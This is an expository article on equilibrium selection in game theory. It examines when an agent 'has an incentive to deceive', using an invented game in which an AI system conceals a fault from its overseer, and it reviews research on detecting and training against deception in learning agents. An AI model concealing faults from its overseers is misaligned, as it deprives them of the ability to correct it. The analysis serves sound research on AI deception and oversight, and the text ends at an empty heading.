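# Multiple equilibria and why claims about incentives depend on which one is selected

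## What is an equilibrium, and why do games often have several?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a combination of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own plan. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and behaviour can differ completely between them. An agent may deceive in one equilibrium and be honest in another, even though the rules and payoffs are the same. To be complete, a claim that such an agent "has an incentive to deceive" must include which equilibrium it refers to, or that it holds in all of them. Game theorists use the term equilibrium selection for any argument or process that singles out one equilibrium among several, and they have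 worked on the problem since Nash's papers of the early 1950s.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation it may face, including situations that may never arise. A payoff is a number that expresses how highly a player ranks an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that payoffs can't be compared between players, so two players who each receive a 4 aren't necessarily equally well off. Nash's concept applies to non-cooperative games, in which no court or other outside power enforces promises between the players.

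A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the others' strategies. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. Many games have no dominant strategy, so each player has to predict what the others will do while they try to predict what it will do. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, addressed this circularity by considering combinations of strategies, one for each player. A combination is an equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all players announced their equilibrium strategies simultaneously, nobody would want to reconsider.

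An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. In an example from Nash, two players each get 1 if both pick their first option and 0 otherwise. Both picking their second option is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. It is not strict, because neither would lose by switching alone, and Nash listed it as an example of instability.

An equilibrium is pure if every player chooses one strategy with certainty, and mixed if at least one player randomizes. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. For any pair of faces, the loser would do better by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed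 strategies are allowed, so the difficulty in analyzing finite games is more often that they have several.

### The disclosure game

The disclosure game is an invented example of this problem. An AI system has found a fault in its own work and can disclose or conceal it. Without seeing the system's choice, its overseer chooses either a lenient policy (repair the fault and keep the system running) or a strict one (inspect heavily and shut the system down over any fault). The payoffs are illustrative and are not based on measurements of any real system. The AI system's payoff is listed first in each cell.

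| | Overseer is lenient | Overseer is strict |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| AI conceals | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the overseer is lenient, the AI system gets 4 from disclosing and 3 from concealing, so it does better to disclose. An overseer who expects disclosure gets 4 from leniency and 3 from strictness, so leniency is a best response, and disclosure with leniency is an equilibrium. If the overseer is strict, the AI system gets 0 from disclosing and 2 from concealing, so it does better to conceal. An overseer who expects concealment gets 2 from strictness and 0 from leniency, so concealment with strictness is also an equilibrium. Both are strict equilibria, which means, regardless of how strict the overseer is, that a player who deviates alone does worse. The deviating player loses 1 in the disclosure equilibrium and 2 in the concealment equilibrium. Both players prefer the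 disclosure equilibrium, but neither can reach it from the concealment equilibrium by acting alone.

Let p be the probability the AI system gives to the overseer being lenient. Disclosing has an expected payoff of 4p and concealing has 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so disclosing is better when p > 2/3. The overseer's calculation is the same, with q as the probability it gives to disclosure. Leniency has an expected payoff of 4q and strictness has 2 + q, so leniency is better when q > 2/3. Two thirds is the game's belief threshold, the probability a player must give to the other's cooperative action before its own cooperative action is better. This threshold is demanding, because an AI system that puts the chance of leniency at 60 per cent still does better to conceal, by 2.6 to 2.4, even though it thinks leniency is more likely than not.

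The disclosure game has a similar structure to the stag hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to open its account. Two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each choose whether to keep hunting a deer, which takes both of them, or settle for a hare, which one can catch alone. If a deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare 1 and a failed deer hunt 0, the threshold is only one half. The amount of trust a good equilibrium needs depends on the payoffs, so it can differ a lot between two games with the same pair of equilibria.

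A player whose belief is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between its two actions. In the mixed equilibrium, both players are at this threshold. The AI system discloses with probability 2/3, the overseer is lenient with probability 2/3, and neither can gain by changing its probabilities. Each player's expected payoff is 8/3 (about 2.67), which is more than it gets from concealment with strictness but well below what it gets from disclosure with leniency. The actions are mismatched with probability 4/9, either as disclosure with strictness or as concealment with leniency.

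In the mixed equilibrium, each player randomizes in exactly the proportion that keeps the other indifferent, but has no reason of its own to stick to that proportion. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, discusses this difficulty and a remedy proposed by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi interpreted the probabilities as one player's uncertainty about what the other will do, so no one has to toss a coin over an important decision. Van Damme also reports that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, and that those with k pure equilibria have at least k − 1 mixed ones. The third equilibrium of the disclosure game fits this general pattern.

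### A game that needs no selection

The prisoner's dilemma makes a useful contrast. As Holt and Roth recount, it began as an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, to show that Nash's equilibrium would not always predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard and supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In a common version, two players meet once and each cooperates or defects:

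| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p and defecting yields 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever the player believes p to be. Defection is therefore dominant. Nash observed that no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed.

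Here the sentence "each player has an incentive to defect" is complete as it stands. It describes the payoffs but does not predict what players will do. Holt and Roth note that players in the original experiment, and in many later ones, often managed some cooperation. Both games can leave the players with an outcome they both dislike, but for different reasons. In the dilemma, each player gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation. In the disclosure game, nobody gains by abandoning disclosure and leniency, but the players may not expect it of each other.

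### Where the extra equilibria come from

The most familiar source of multiple equilibria is a gain from matching. In a pure coordination game, two players each pick one of n options and get 1 if they pick the same one and 0 otherwise. Each option gives a pure equilibrium in which both players pick it. Each group of two or more options gives a mixed equilibrium in which both players pick evenly at random from the group. Nobody gains by deviating, because every option in the group has the same chance of a match and options outside it have none. These are the only equilibria, one for each non-empty set of options, so there are 2^n − 1 in all, which is 3 with two options, 7 with three and 1,023 with ten. Nash's 1951 paper includes a two-option game of this kind, in which each player loses 10 if they fail to match, and lists its three equilibria. Unlike the equilibria of the disclosure game,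 the pure equilibria here all have the same value, so the payoffs give players no reason to prefer one to another.

Repetition adds equilibria even to a game that has only one when people play it once. Suppose the two players of the dilemma meet again and again, with no known last round, and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is the discount factor, and it can also express the chance that there will be a next round. Let both players follow this strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Each gets 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks off gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

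3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so δ ≥ 1/2. Players who give the next round at least half the weight of the present one can sustain cooperation through the threat of permanent punishment. But constant defection remains an equilibrium too, for every δ, because against someone who will always defect there is nothing to gain from ever cooperating. So repetition has turned "each player has an incentive to defect" into a claim that is true in one equilibrium and false in another. (A known last round would undo this. Both players would defect in it, so neither would have anything to protect in the round before, and the reasoning runs back to the start.)

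Permanent punishment and constant defection are only two of a very large number of equilibria. According to the folk theorem, for which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1986 work by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, players who care enough about the future can sustain as an equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. In the dilemma, that worst payoff is 1. For example, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third round. Their averages would be 2 and about 3.67, and sufficiently patient players would both keep to this arrangement if the penalty for leaving it were permanent defection. Saying only that some behaviour "is an equilibrium" is therefore not very informative when an interaction has no fixed end.

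The remaining source is easier to overlook. A strategy covers situations that never arise, and Nash's definition puts little restraint on what a player plans for them, since a plan that never comes into play costs nothing. Let the overseer in the disclosure game move first and openly, so that the AI system sees the policy before it chooses. The AI system's strategy now needs two parts, one for each policy, and the game has three pure equilibria:

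- The overseer is lenient; the AI system would disclose under leniency and conceal under strictness.
- The overseer is lenient; the AI system would disclose under either policy.
- The overseer is strict; the AI system would conceal under either policy.

In both equilibria with a lenient overseer, an observer sees a lenient policy and an honest system, and cannot tell what the system would do under a strict overseer. In the equilibrium with a strict overseer, the overseer avoids leniency because the AI system plans to respond to it by concealing. That plan is an empty threat, because under a lenient overseer the system would get 4 by disclosing and only 3 by concealing.

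*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) builds a similar example out of one of Nash's games and describes the standard remedy, the economist Reinhard Selten's requirement of subgame perfection. The strategies must form an equilibrium from every point at which a self-contained part of the game begins, including points that nobody reaches. The only equilibrium that passes pairs a lenient overseer with an AI system that plans to disclose under leniency and conceal under strictness. The remedy is limited, though, because when the AI system and the overseer choose at the same time, there are no later points to check, and all the equilibria of the original game survive. In the repeated dilemma, permanent punishment (given δ ≥ 1/2) and constant defection both pass, because defecting for ever is an equilibrium of whatever remains of the game.

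### Why expect an equilibrium at all?

Nash gave two justifications for the concept of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis. The mathematician Harold Kuhn said, in a seminar he chaired and published with colleagues, that neither appears elsewhere in Nash's publications.

One justification for equilibrium rests on what rational players would deduce. Suppose a theory predicts how rational people will play a game, and the players know the theory. If the prediction is not an equilibrium, at least one player who believes it does better by acting against it, so the prediction fails. A unique prediction that players can work out for themselves, and would still follow once they knew it, must therefore be an equilibrium. Holt and Roth similarly argue that if the advice given to all players is not an equilibrium, it is bad advice for at least one of them, provided the others follow theirs. Nash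 called this deductive reading of equilibrium "rationalistic and idealizing".

His other justification, the "mass-action" interpretation, treats an equilibrium as a state in which populations settle. It assumes a large population for each role in the game, with one member of each drawn at random for every play. These people need not know the structure of the game or reason well about it. They learn from experience which strategies work well and use those. If the shares of each population using each strategy stop changing, every strategy still in use must be a best response to what the other populations are doing, so the shares together form an equilibrium.

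The deductive argument assumes that the equilibrium is unique, so several equilibria undermine it. Van Damme asks how a rational prediction can be unique when the game has more than one equilibrium, and the disclosure game shows why this is hard to answer. The AI system can reason that the overseer will be lenient if the overseer expects disclosure, and that the overseer will expect disclosure if it thinks the AI system expects leniency. Each step is sound, but the same reasoning is equally sound for strictness and concealment, and the players' rationality does not determine which equilibrium they choose. One could add the principle that rational players will choose the equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 4, but the definition of equilibrium does not contain it, and each player would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other accepts it.

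Players can each choose a strategy from some equilibrium and still not end up in one. If the AI system discloses, expecting one equilibrium, and the overseer is strict, expecting the other, the AI system gets 0 and their strategies do not form an equilibrium. Nash reserved the word "solvable" for games in which this cannot happen because any exchange of strategies between equilibria yields another equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are solvable in this sense, but the disclosure game is not. The advice "play your part in an equilibrium" rules out nothing in the disclosure game, since disclosing, concealing, leniency and strictness are each part of an equilibrium.

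Nash knew of the difficulty. One of his 1951 examples is a game with two pure equilibria, where each player prefers a different one. He commented only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them, which describes how people play but doesn't follow from rationality. Harsanyi and Selten later tried to select a single equilibrium by adding further principles, including a comparison of how risky the equilibria are.

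The population argument holds up better because it doesn't require a unique equilibrium. A population can settle at either pure equilibrium of the disclosure game, depending on where it starts and how its members adjust. If AI systems customarily concealed and overseers were customarily strict, each would be giving a best response to the other side's behavior, and nothing in their experience would give them a reason to change.

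## What does it mean to say that an agent has an incentive to deceive?

The phrase "has an incentive to deceive" can stand for at least four claims:

- Deceiving pays against one particular policy of the other player.
- The agent deceives in some equilibrium.
- The agent deceives in every equilibrium.
- Deceiving is dominant, so it pays whatever the other player does.

Ignoring ties in payoffs, each claim implies the ones listed above it but not the ones below it. If deceiving is a dominant strategy, the agent deceives in every equilibrium. If the agent deceives in every equilibrium, it deceives in at least one, because every finite game has an equilibrium. If it deceives in at least one equilibrium, deceiving is a best response to the other player's policy there, so the agent does better by deceiving against that policy.

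### The four claims in the disclosure game

We can count concealment as deception for now. An agent then benefits from deceiving a strict overseer but not a lenient one. An analyst who already knows the overseer's policy can compare the agent's outcomes with and without concealment, without needing a theory of equilibrium.

The AI system also conceals in some equilibrium: with certainty in the one where the overseer is strict, and with probability 1/3 in the mixed one. But in the disclosure equilibrium it would lose 1 by concealing, so it does not conceal in every equilibrium, and concealing is not dominant. The two weaker claims are therefore true of the disclosure game, and the two stronger ones are false.

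Deception can give an agent a higher payoff against some policy without occurring in any equilibrium. Suppose the overseer's payoffs from strictness were 3 lower than in the original game. Strictness would then give it 0 against disclosure and −1 against concealment, while leniency would still give it 4 and 0. Leniency would be dominant, and disclosure with leniency would be the only equilibrium. The agent would still do better by concealing against a strict overseer, but no overseer with these payoffs would choose to be strict.

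Deception can also occur in every equilibrium without being a dominant strategy, as in a simplified form of poker. Two players each put 1 in the pot. One of them looks at a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and either stops or bets 1 more. If she stops, she wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one. If she bets, her opponent either folds and loses his 1, or calls by adding 1 himself, and the card again determines who wins. If she never bluffed by betting on a low card, he would fold whenever she bet, so bluffing would be profitable. If she always bluffed with a low card, he would always call, and she would do better to stop. In the only equilibrium, she bluffs with a third of her low cards and he calls two-thirds of her bets. Bluffing is still not dominant, because against an opponent who always calls, it loses 2 while stopping loses only 1.

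Unlike a bet, which costs money if it fails, a message in a "cheap-talk" game affects payoffs only through the listener's response. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as sending a message that leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages. A speaker cannot deceive a listener who ignores every message, so no cheap-talk game has deception in every equilibrium.

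Whether a speaker lies depends even less on the payoffs. In one equilibrium, a speaker truthfully says "yes" or "no" and the listener believes it. If the speaker swaps the two words and the listener swaps their interpretation, the listener learns just as much and both payoffs stay the same. This is still an equilibrium, but now every statement is a lie. Sobel proves that, given a shared language, any cheap-talk outcome in which messages influence the listener can arise from a dishonest equilibrium like this one. We therefore cannot conclude from the payoffs of such a game that a speaker has an incentive to lie.

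### The war game

Concealment in the disclosure game is only a loose stand-in for deception. The overseer chooses without seeing what the AI system did, so concealing cannot influence the overseer's choice. In the concealment equilibrium, the overseer correctly expects concealment. Proper deception requires a player to observe something about the other and draw a false conclusion from it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses such a game to test two ways of training agents not to deceive. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The sender knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the sender's type, and decides whether to attack. The sender gets 2 if the target spares it, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak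 sender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. In the table, the sender's payoff comes first.

| | Target spares | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sender defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong sender retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak sender defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak sender retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both types defend. Defending then tells the target nothing, and it still gives probability 0.9 to the sender being strong. Sparing gives the target 0.9 on average and attacking gives it 0.1, so it spares. A strong sender gets 3, the most it can get. A weak sender gets 2, and might do better by retreating. If the target attacks a retreating sender with probability a, a weak sender that retreats gets

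1 + 2(1 − a) = 3 − 2a.

This is at most 2 when a is at least 1/2. Each attack probability from 1/2 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium in which both types defend. The sender's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 in all of them.

Now suppose both types retreat. The target learns nothing about the sender's type from this either, so it spares the sender. A weak sender gets 3 and has no reason to switch. A strong sender gets 2, and would get 3 − 2a by defending if the target attacked defenders with probability a. Again, it has no reason to switch if a is at least 1/2. The sender's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1.

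The target always spares and the sender is usually strong, so the target gets 0.9 in both families and is indifferent between them. The sender does better on average when both types defend, but a weak sender does better when both types retreat.

These are the only equilibria. If each type took its preferred action, the target would attack anyone who retreated, and a weak sender would get 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would defend. If each type took the other's preferred action, the target would attack defenders, and a weak sender would avoid attack by retreating. Randomizing adds no further equilibria. A strong sender is indifferent only if defending raises its chance of attack by exactly 1/2, and a weak sender only if retreating raises its chance by that amount, so the two types can't both randomize. If only one type randomizes, one of the two actions reveals the sender's type,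 and once the target responds to that, one of the types does better by switching.

The threat of attack sustains each family of equilibria, though the target never has to carry it out. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, attribute the large number of equilibria in such games partly to threats of this kind. Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat, because the target does not know the sender's type when it responds, so no self-contained part of the game begins at that point. The threat can also be rational, since attacking is a best response if the target believes there is at least a 1/2 probability that a sender who breaks the pattern is weak.

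### Belief, intention and deception

Sahbane and colleagues use definitions from Ward and others that refer only to behaviour, so they avoid any question about an AI system's mental states.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative, called the reference policy. This means that if the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the alternative would suit the agent just as well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to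 cause the payout. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

A sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

In one equilibrium, both types of sender defend, and the target is certain to attack anyone who retreats. When the sender is weak, the target does not attack, just as it would not if it had seen that the sender was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the sender was weak. The target therefore believes the proposition "the sender is strong", which is false. The sender does not believe it, because it would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak.

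The paper tests for intention using an honest reference policy, in which a strong sender defends and a weak sender retreats. Against this target, the honest policy gives the sender 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, slightly less than the 2.9 from always defending. If the target were certain not to attack, the sender would prefer the honest policy, which would give 3. The sender's reason for always defending is therefore to avoid an attack, and all three conditions hold.

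### The same test when both types retreat

In the equilibria where both types retreat, the conditions about belief hold again for a weak sender. The target does not attack, but would have attacked if it had learned that the sender was weak, so it falsely believes that the sender is strong. The sender would retreat whatever its type, so it does not believe that it is strong.

The verdict then depends on intention, which depends on the reference policy. The table compares the sender's equilibrium payoff with the payoff each reference policy would give if the target were certain not to attack. "Yes" means the reference policy's payoff would be at least as high, so the sender counts as intending to prevent an attack.

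| Reference policy | Payoff without attacks | Both types defend (2.9) | Both types retreat (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Always defend | 2.9 | Same policy | Yes |
| Always retreat | 2.1 | No | Same policy |
| Strong retreats, weak defends | 2.0 | No | No |

Whether a weak sender counts as deceiving the target depends on the reference policy. A weak sender that retreats counts as deceiving if the reference is the honest policy or "always defend", but not if it is the policy in which each type does what the other prefers. A weak sender that defends counts as deceiving relative to the honest policy, but not relative to "always retreat".

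It is odd to conclude that a weak sender deceives when it retreats, because the honest policy also requires it to retreat. Only the strong sender departs from that policy. The oddity arises because intention is judged for the policy as a whole, as in the paper's worked example, while the false belief occurs in only one of the two situations.

Under Ward and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent intends an outcome only in those situations where the outcome must be guaranteed for the reference policy to do as well as the agent's own. When both types defend, the sender gets 2.9. The honest policy would get 2.8, and it falls short only because the target attacks a weak sender that retreats. Guaranteeing that a weak sender is safe would raise the honest policy to 3. The sender therefore intends to prevent an attack when it is weak. Since this is also when the target is mistaken, the sender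 deceives.

When both types retreat and the target is certain to attack defenders, the honest policy gives an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack a strong sender raises this to 3. The same guarantee for a weak sender adds nothing, because the target already doesn't attack anyone who retreats. The sender therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is strong, and in that case the target's belief is true. Intention and false belief never occur together, so there is no deception. The result is the same with "always defend" as the reference. Sahbane and colleagues' procedure for detecting deception checks the situations one at a time, so it is closer to this strict version than their worked example is.

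Sobel's definition needs no reference policy, because it compares a message with every other message the sender could have sent. On this definition, a weak sender deceives in both families, because the action it didn't take would have left the target closer to the truth. The target assigns probability 0.1 to the sender being weak after seeing the action both types take, but would assign at least 1/2 after seeing the other action, if its threat to attack is sensible.

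Sobel's narrower concept of a bluff does separate the families. A bluff is a deceptive action that the sender would not take if the other player knew the truth. A target that knew the sender was weak would attack whatever the sender did, so the sender would retreat and get 1 rather than defend and get 0. A weak sender is therefore bluffing if it defends but not if it retreats. A strong sender that retreats would act differently if the target knew its type, but it isn't bluffing, because retreating isn't deceptive when defending would have left the target less sure that the sender was strong.

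The claim that the sender deceives in every equilibrium of the war game is therefore true under Sobel's definition of deception, but false under his definition of a bluff and under the strict definition of intention. Deceiving is not dominant under any of these definitions, since a weak sender facing a target that never attacks does better to retreat, and a strong sender does better to defend. Anyone who claims that an agent has an incentive to deceive has to specify the equilibrium and the definition separately.

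### Training against a fixed target

Sahbane and colleagues trained senders in the war game with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries policies and keeps those that earn more reward. Without a safeguard, the sender learned always to defend, which the researchers class as deceptive. With either of two safeguards, it learned the honest policy. One safeguard, called path-specific objectives, removes the sender's influence on the target's decision during training, so that only the sender's preference between defending and retreating remains. The other, called shielding, rejects any new policy that it detects as deceptive.

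Only the sender learned in these experiments. The target followed a fixed policy of attacking a sender if and only if the sender retreated, which is the target's part in an equilibrium where both types of sender defend. By fixing this policy, the authors selected an equilibrium before training began. They call always defending the sender's optimal policy, but it is optimal only against targets that respond in roughly this way.

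Suppose the experimenters had instead fixed the target's strategy to the one from the other family of equilibria, in which it spares those who retreat and attacks those who defend. The sender would then get 2.1 from always retreating, 1.2 from the honest policy and 0.9 from always defending, so without safeguards it would have learned to retreat. Switching from its best policy to the honest one would lose the sender 0.9, compared with 0.1 against the target in the paper. An experimenter could therefore find that removing the sender's influence lowers its payoff slightly or substantially, depending on which target strategy they fixed before training.

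The paper's other game has the same feature. The sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to the target, which then bets on what the sender saw. In one round out of ten, on average, the sender gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The report has no direct effect on payoffs, so this is cheap talk, and there is also a babbling equilibrium in which the target ignores the report. Fixing the target's policy at following the report excludes that equilibrium, in which the sender would have nothing to gain from misreporting. Sahbane and colleagues list the fixed policy among their simplifying assumptions, and they chose games in which the sender seldom benefits from deceiving, so that trusting its signal remains the target's best policy. Their results show that the safeguards can work when the target is trusting, but not that a sender and a target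 learning together would arrive at a deceptive equilibrium.

### The intuitive criterion

A standard argument against the equilibria in which both types retreat uses the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. After a signal that nobody was expected to send, the receiver should rule out any type of sender that could not gain by sending it, whatever sensible response the receiver made. When both types retreat, a weak sender gets 3 and could get at most 2 by defending, while a strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 by defending. A target that sees someone defend should therefore conclude that the sender is strong, and spare it. But then a strong sender does better to defend, so the equilibrium breaks down.

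The equilibria in which both types defend survive the criterion. In these equilibria, only a weak sender could gain by retreating, so the target should conclude that a retreating sender is weak and attack it. The threat of this attack keeps a weak sender from retreating.

The war game has the same structure as the beer-quiche game, which Cho and Kreps made famous. A sender, who is "surly" with probability 0.9 and a "wimp" otherwise, picks a breakfast, and a receiver sees it and decides whether to start a duel. Beer corresponds to defending, quiche to retreating and the duel to an attack. The sender's payoffs also match, with 2 for avoiding the duel and 1 for the preferred breakfast, as given in the lecture slides *Are all perfect Bayesian equilibria reasonable?* Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course, lists two pooling equilibria, one in which both types have beer and one in which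 both have quiche, and notes that the criterion removes the quiche one.

Kreps and Sobel report a common objection that the criterion treats the payoffs of the equilibrium being tested as if players could count on them. In the war game, the argument assumes that a weak sender can keep its payoff of 3 by retreating. But once strong senders defend, retreating marks a sender as weak, so the target attacks and the weak sender gets 1. The weak sender would then rather defend too, so the target would be wrong to conclude that every defender is strong. The mistake is harmless in this game because, even if both types defend, a defender is strong with probability 0.9, and the target still does best to spare it.

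In the war game, the criterion rules out the equilibria without a bluff and keeps those with one. But Kreps and Sobel point out that it rules out no equilibria in cheap talk, where a receiver can always interpret an unexpected message in the same way as an expected one. It also rules out none in the disclosure game, because the overseer sees no signal before it chooses.

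## How do causal models of games answer incentive questions when several equilibria exist?

To judge whether an agent intends to deceive, we have to ask what it would do in different circumstances, for example if the other player were certain not to attack. Such causal questions are harder to answer in games because the other players may change their policies too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops causal games to answer them. A causal game is a diagram of causes and effects that includes the decisions and payoffs of several players. Because a game can have several equilibria, the answer to a question about it is often a set of numbers instead of a single number.

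### The hiring game

The main example is a hiring game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then sees this choice, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker and −1 from rejecting one, and it gets −2 from hiring a lazy worker and 0 from rejecting one.

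If the firm believes the worker is hard-working with probability m, its expected payoff is 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 from hiring and −m from rejecting. Hiring is therefore better for the firm when m is above 1/3.

The causal graph has nodes for temperament, the two decisions and the two payoffs, with arrows running from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the player sees the variable before deciding. An arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision but not to the firm's.

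So far the graph doesn't include how the players choose. Hammond and colleagues add this by attaching a variable called a decision rule to each decision, which specifies what the player does in each situation it may face. (When a player has only one decision, its decision rule is its whole policy.) They attach a similar variable to every other node, to hold its probabilities or payoffs. Arrows run into each decision rule from whatever matters to the player in choosing it. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and vice versa, so these arrows form a loop, and this is why the model can have several equilibria.

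The analyst also has to state how each player chooses. A "rationality relation" lists the decision rules a player might adopt, given all the other variables that matter to it. The relation may be "any best response", which allows several rules when the player is indifferent between them. A rational outcome is a set of policies that satisfies every player's relation at once. If the relation is best response and each player has one decision, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. The hiring game has three kinds:

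- Nobody goes to university. The firm hires workers who did not go. If a worker did go, the firm would hire them with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker gets 5.
- Some workers go. A lazy worker stays away and a hard worker goes with probability 1/2. The firm hires every worker who went and hires those who did not with probability 4/5. The worker gets 4.
- Everybody goes. The firm hires workers who went, and would hire a worker who did not go with some probability of at most 3/5. The worker gets 7/2 on average.

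When nobody goes to university, the firm learns nothing from a worker staying away, so it still gives probability 1/2 to the worker being hard-working, and it hires. The worker gets the job without going, so would not go whatever q is. When everybody goes, a lazy worker gets 3. Staying away would give that worker five times the probability of being hired without university, so that probability can't exceed 3/5. When some go, a worker who stayed away is hard-working with probability 1/3, so the firm is willing to randomize over hiring them. A hard worker then gets 4 by either going or staying away. The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all these equilibria, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

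### Stricter assumptions about the players

An analyst can shrink the set of rational outcomes by assuming more about the players. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) had already adapted two such assumptions, subgame perfection and trembling-hand perfection, to graphs of this type. Trembling-hand perfection keeps an equilibrium only if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player makes rare mistakes.

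Neither subgame perfection nor allowing for mistakes narrows the set of equilibria in the hiring game. The game has no self-contained part to which subgame perfection could apply. To see the effect of mistakes, suppose that no worker intends to go to university but a few go by accident. The firm should reject anyone who went if lazy workers make this mistake more than twice as often as hard workers, and hire anyone who went if the ratio is below two. Since the theory doesn't specify how often each type makes mistakes, every value of q remains possible. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out any values either, because neither type of worker could gain by going.

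The graph can help in other games, though, such as a variation in which the firm cares only about whether the worker has a degree, not about temperament. A conventional game tree still has no self-contained part, because the firm doesn't know the worker's temperament when it decides. But the causal graph has no arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, so the firm's ignorance doesn't matter, and its decision can be analyzed separately after each choice by the worker. Subgame perfection then rules out empty threats that it would not rule out in the tree.

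Looser assumptions can instead add rational outcomes. If players accept any policy within a small margin of the best one, every equilibrium is still a rational outcome, but other outcomes may be too. A claim about every rational outcome may then fail, so anyone who makes one has to state how they assume players choose.

### Incentives of a single agent

Earlier definitions of incentives, which Hammond and colleagues restate in their notation, cover a single agent making a single decision. An agent has a response incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, a change in the variable would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. It has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, it could change its expected payoff by changing the variable alone.

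A condition on "every optimal policy" is manageable for one agent, because all its optimal policies have the same expected payoff and differ only in how they break ties. In a game, whether a policy is optimal depends on the other agents' policies. In the disclosure game, for example, the AI system's optimal policy depends on how likely the overseer is to be lenient. The training experiments in the war game were single-agent problems because the target's policy was fixed.

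Hammond and colleagues apply the single-agent definitions to an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the same reward but only the human knows what the reward depends on. They assume that only the robot's last decision remains. The robot can learn about the human's preferences from the human's last action, so the graph allows an incentive to respond to those preferences. It also allows an incentive to influence the next state of the environment, on which the reward depends.

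A graph can only show that such an incentive to respond is possible for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. If the human acted the same way whatever their preferences, the robot would learn nothing from the action and have nothing to respond to. Whether the incentive exists therefore depends on the human's policy, and the human and robot may have several equilibria in which they communicate differently.

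For games in general, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any rational outcome. They leave the definitions to future work and warn that the extension is not trivial. For example, extra information never harms an agent acting alone, but it can harm a player whose opponents know about it.

### How to make an answer definite

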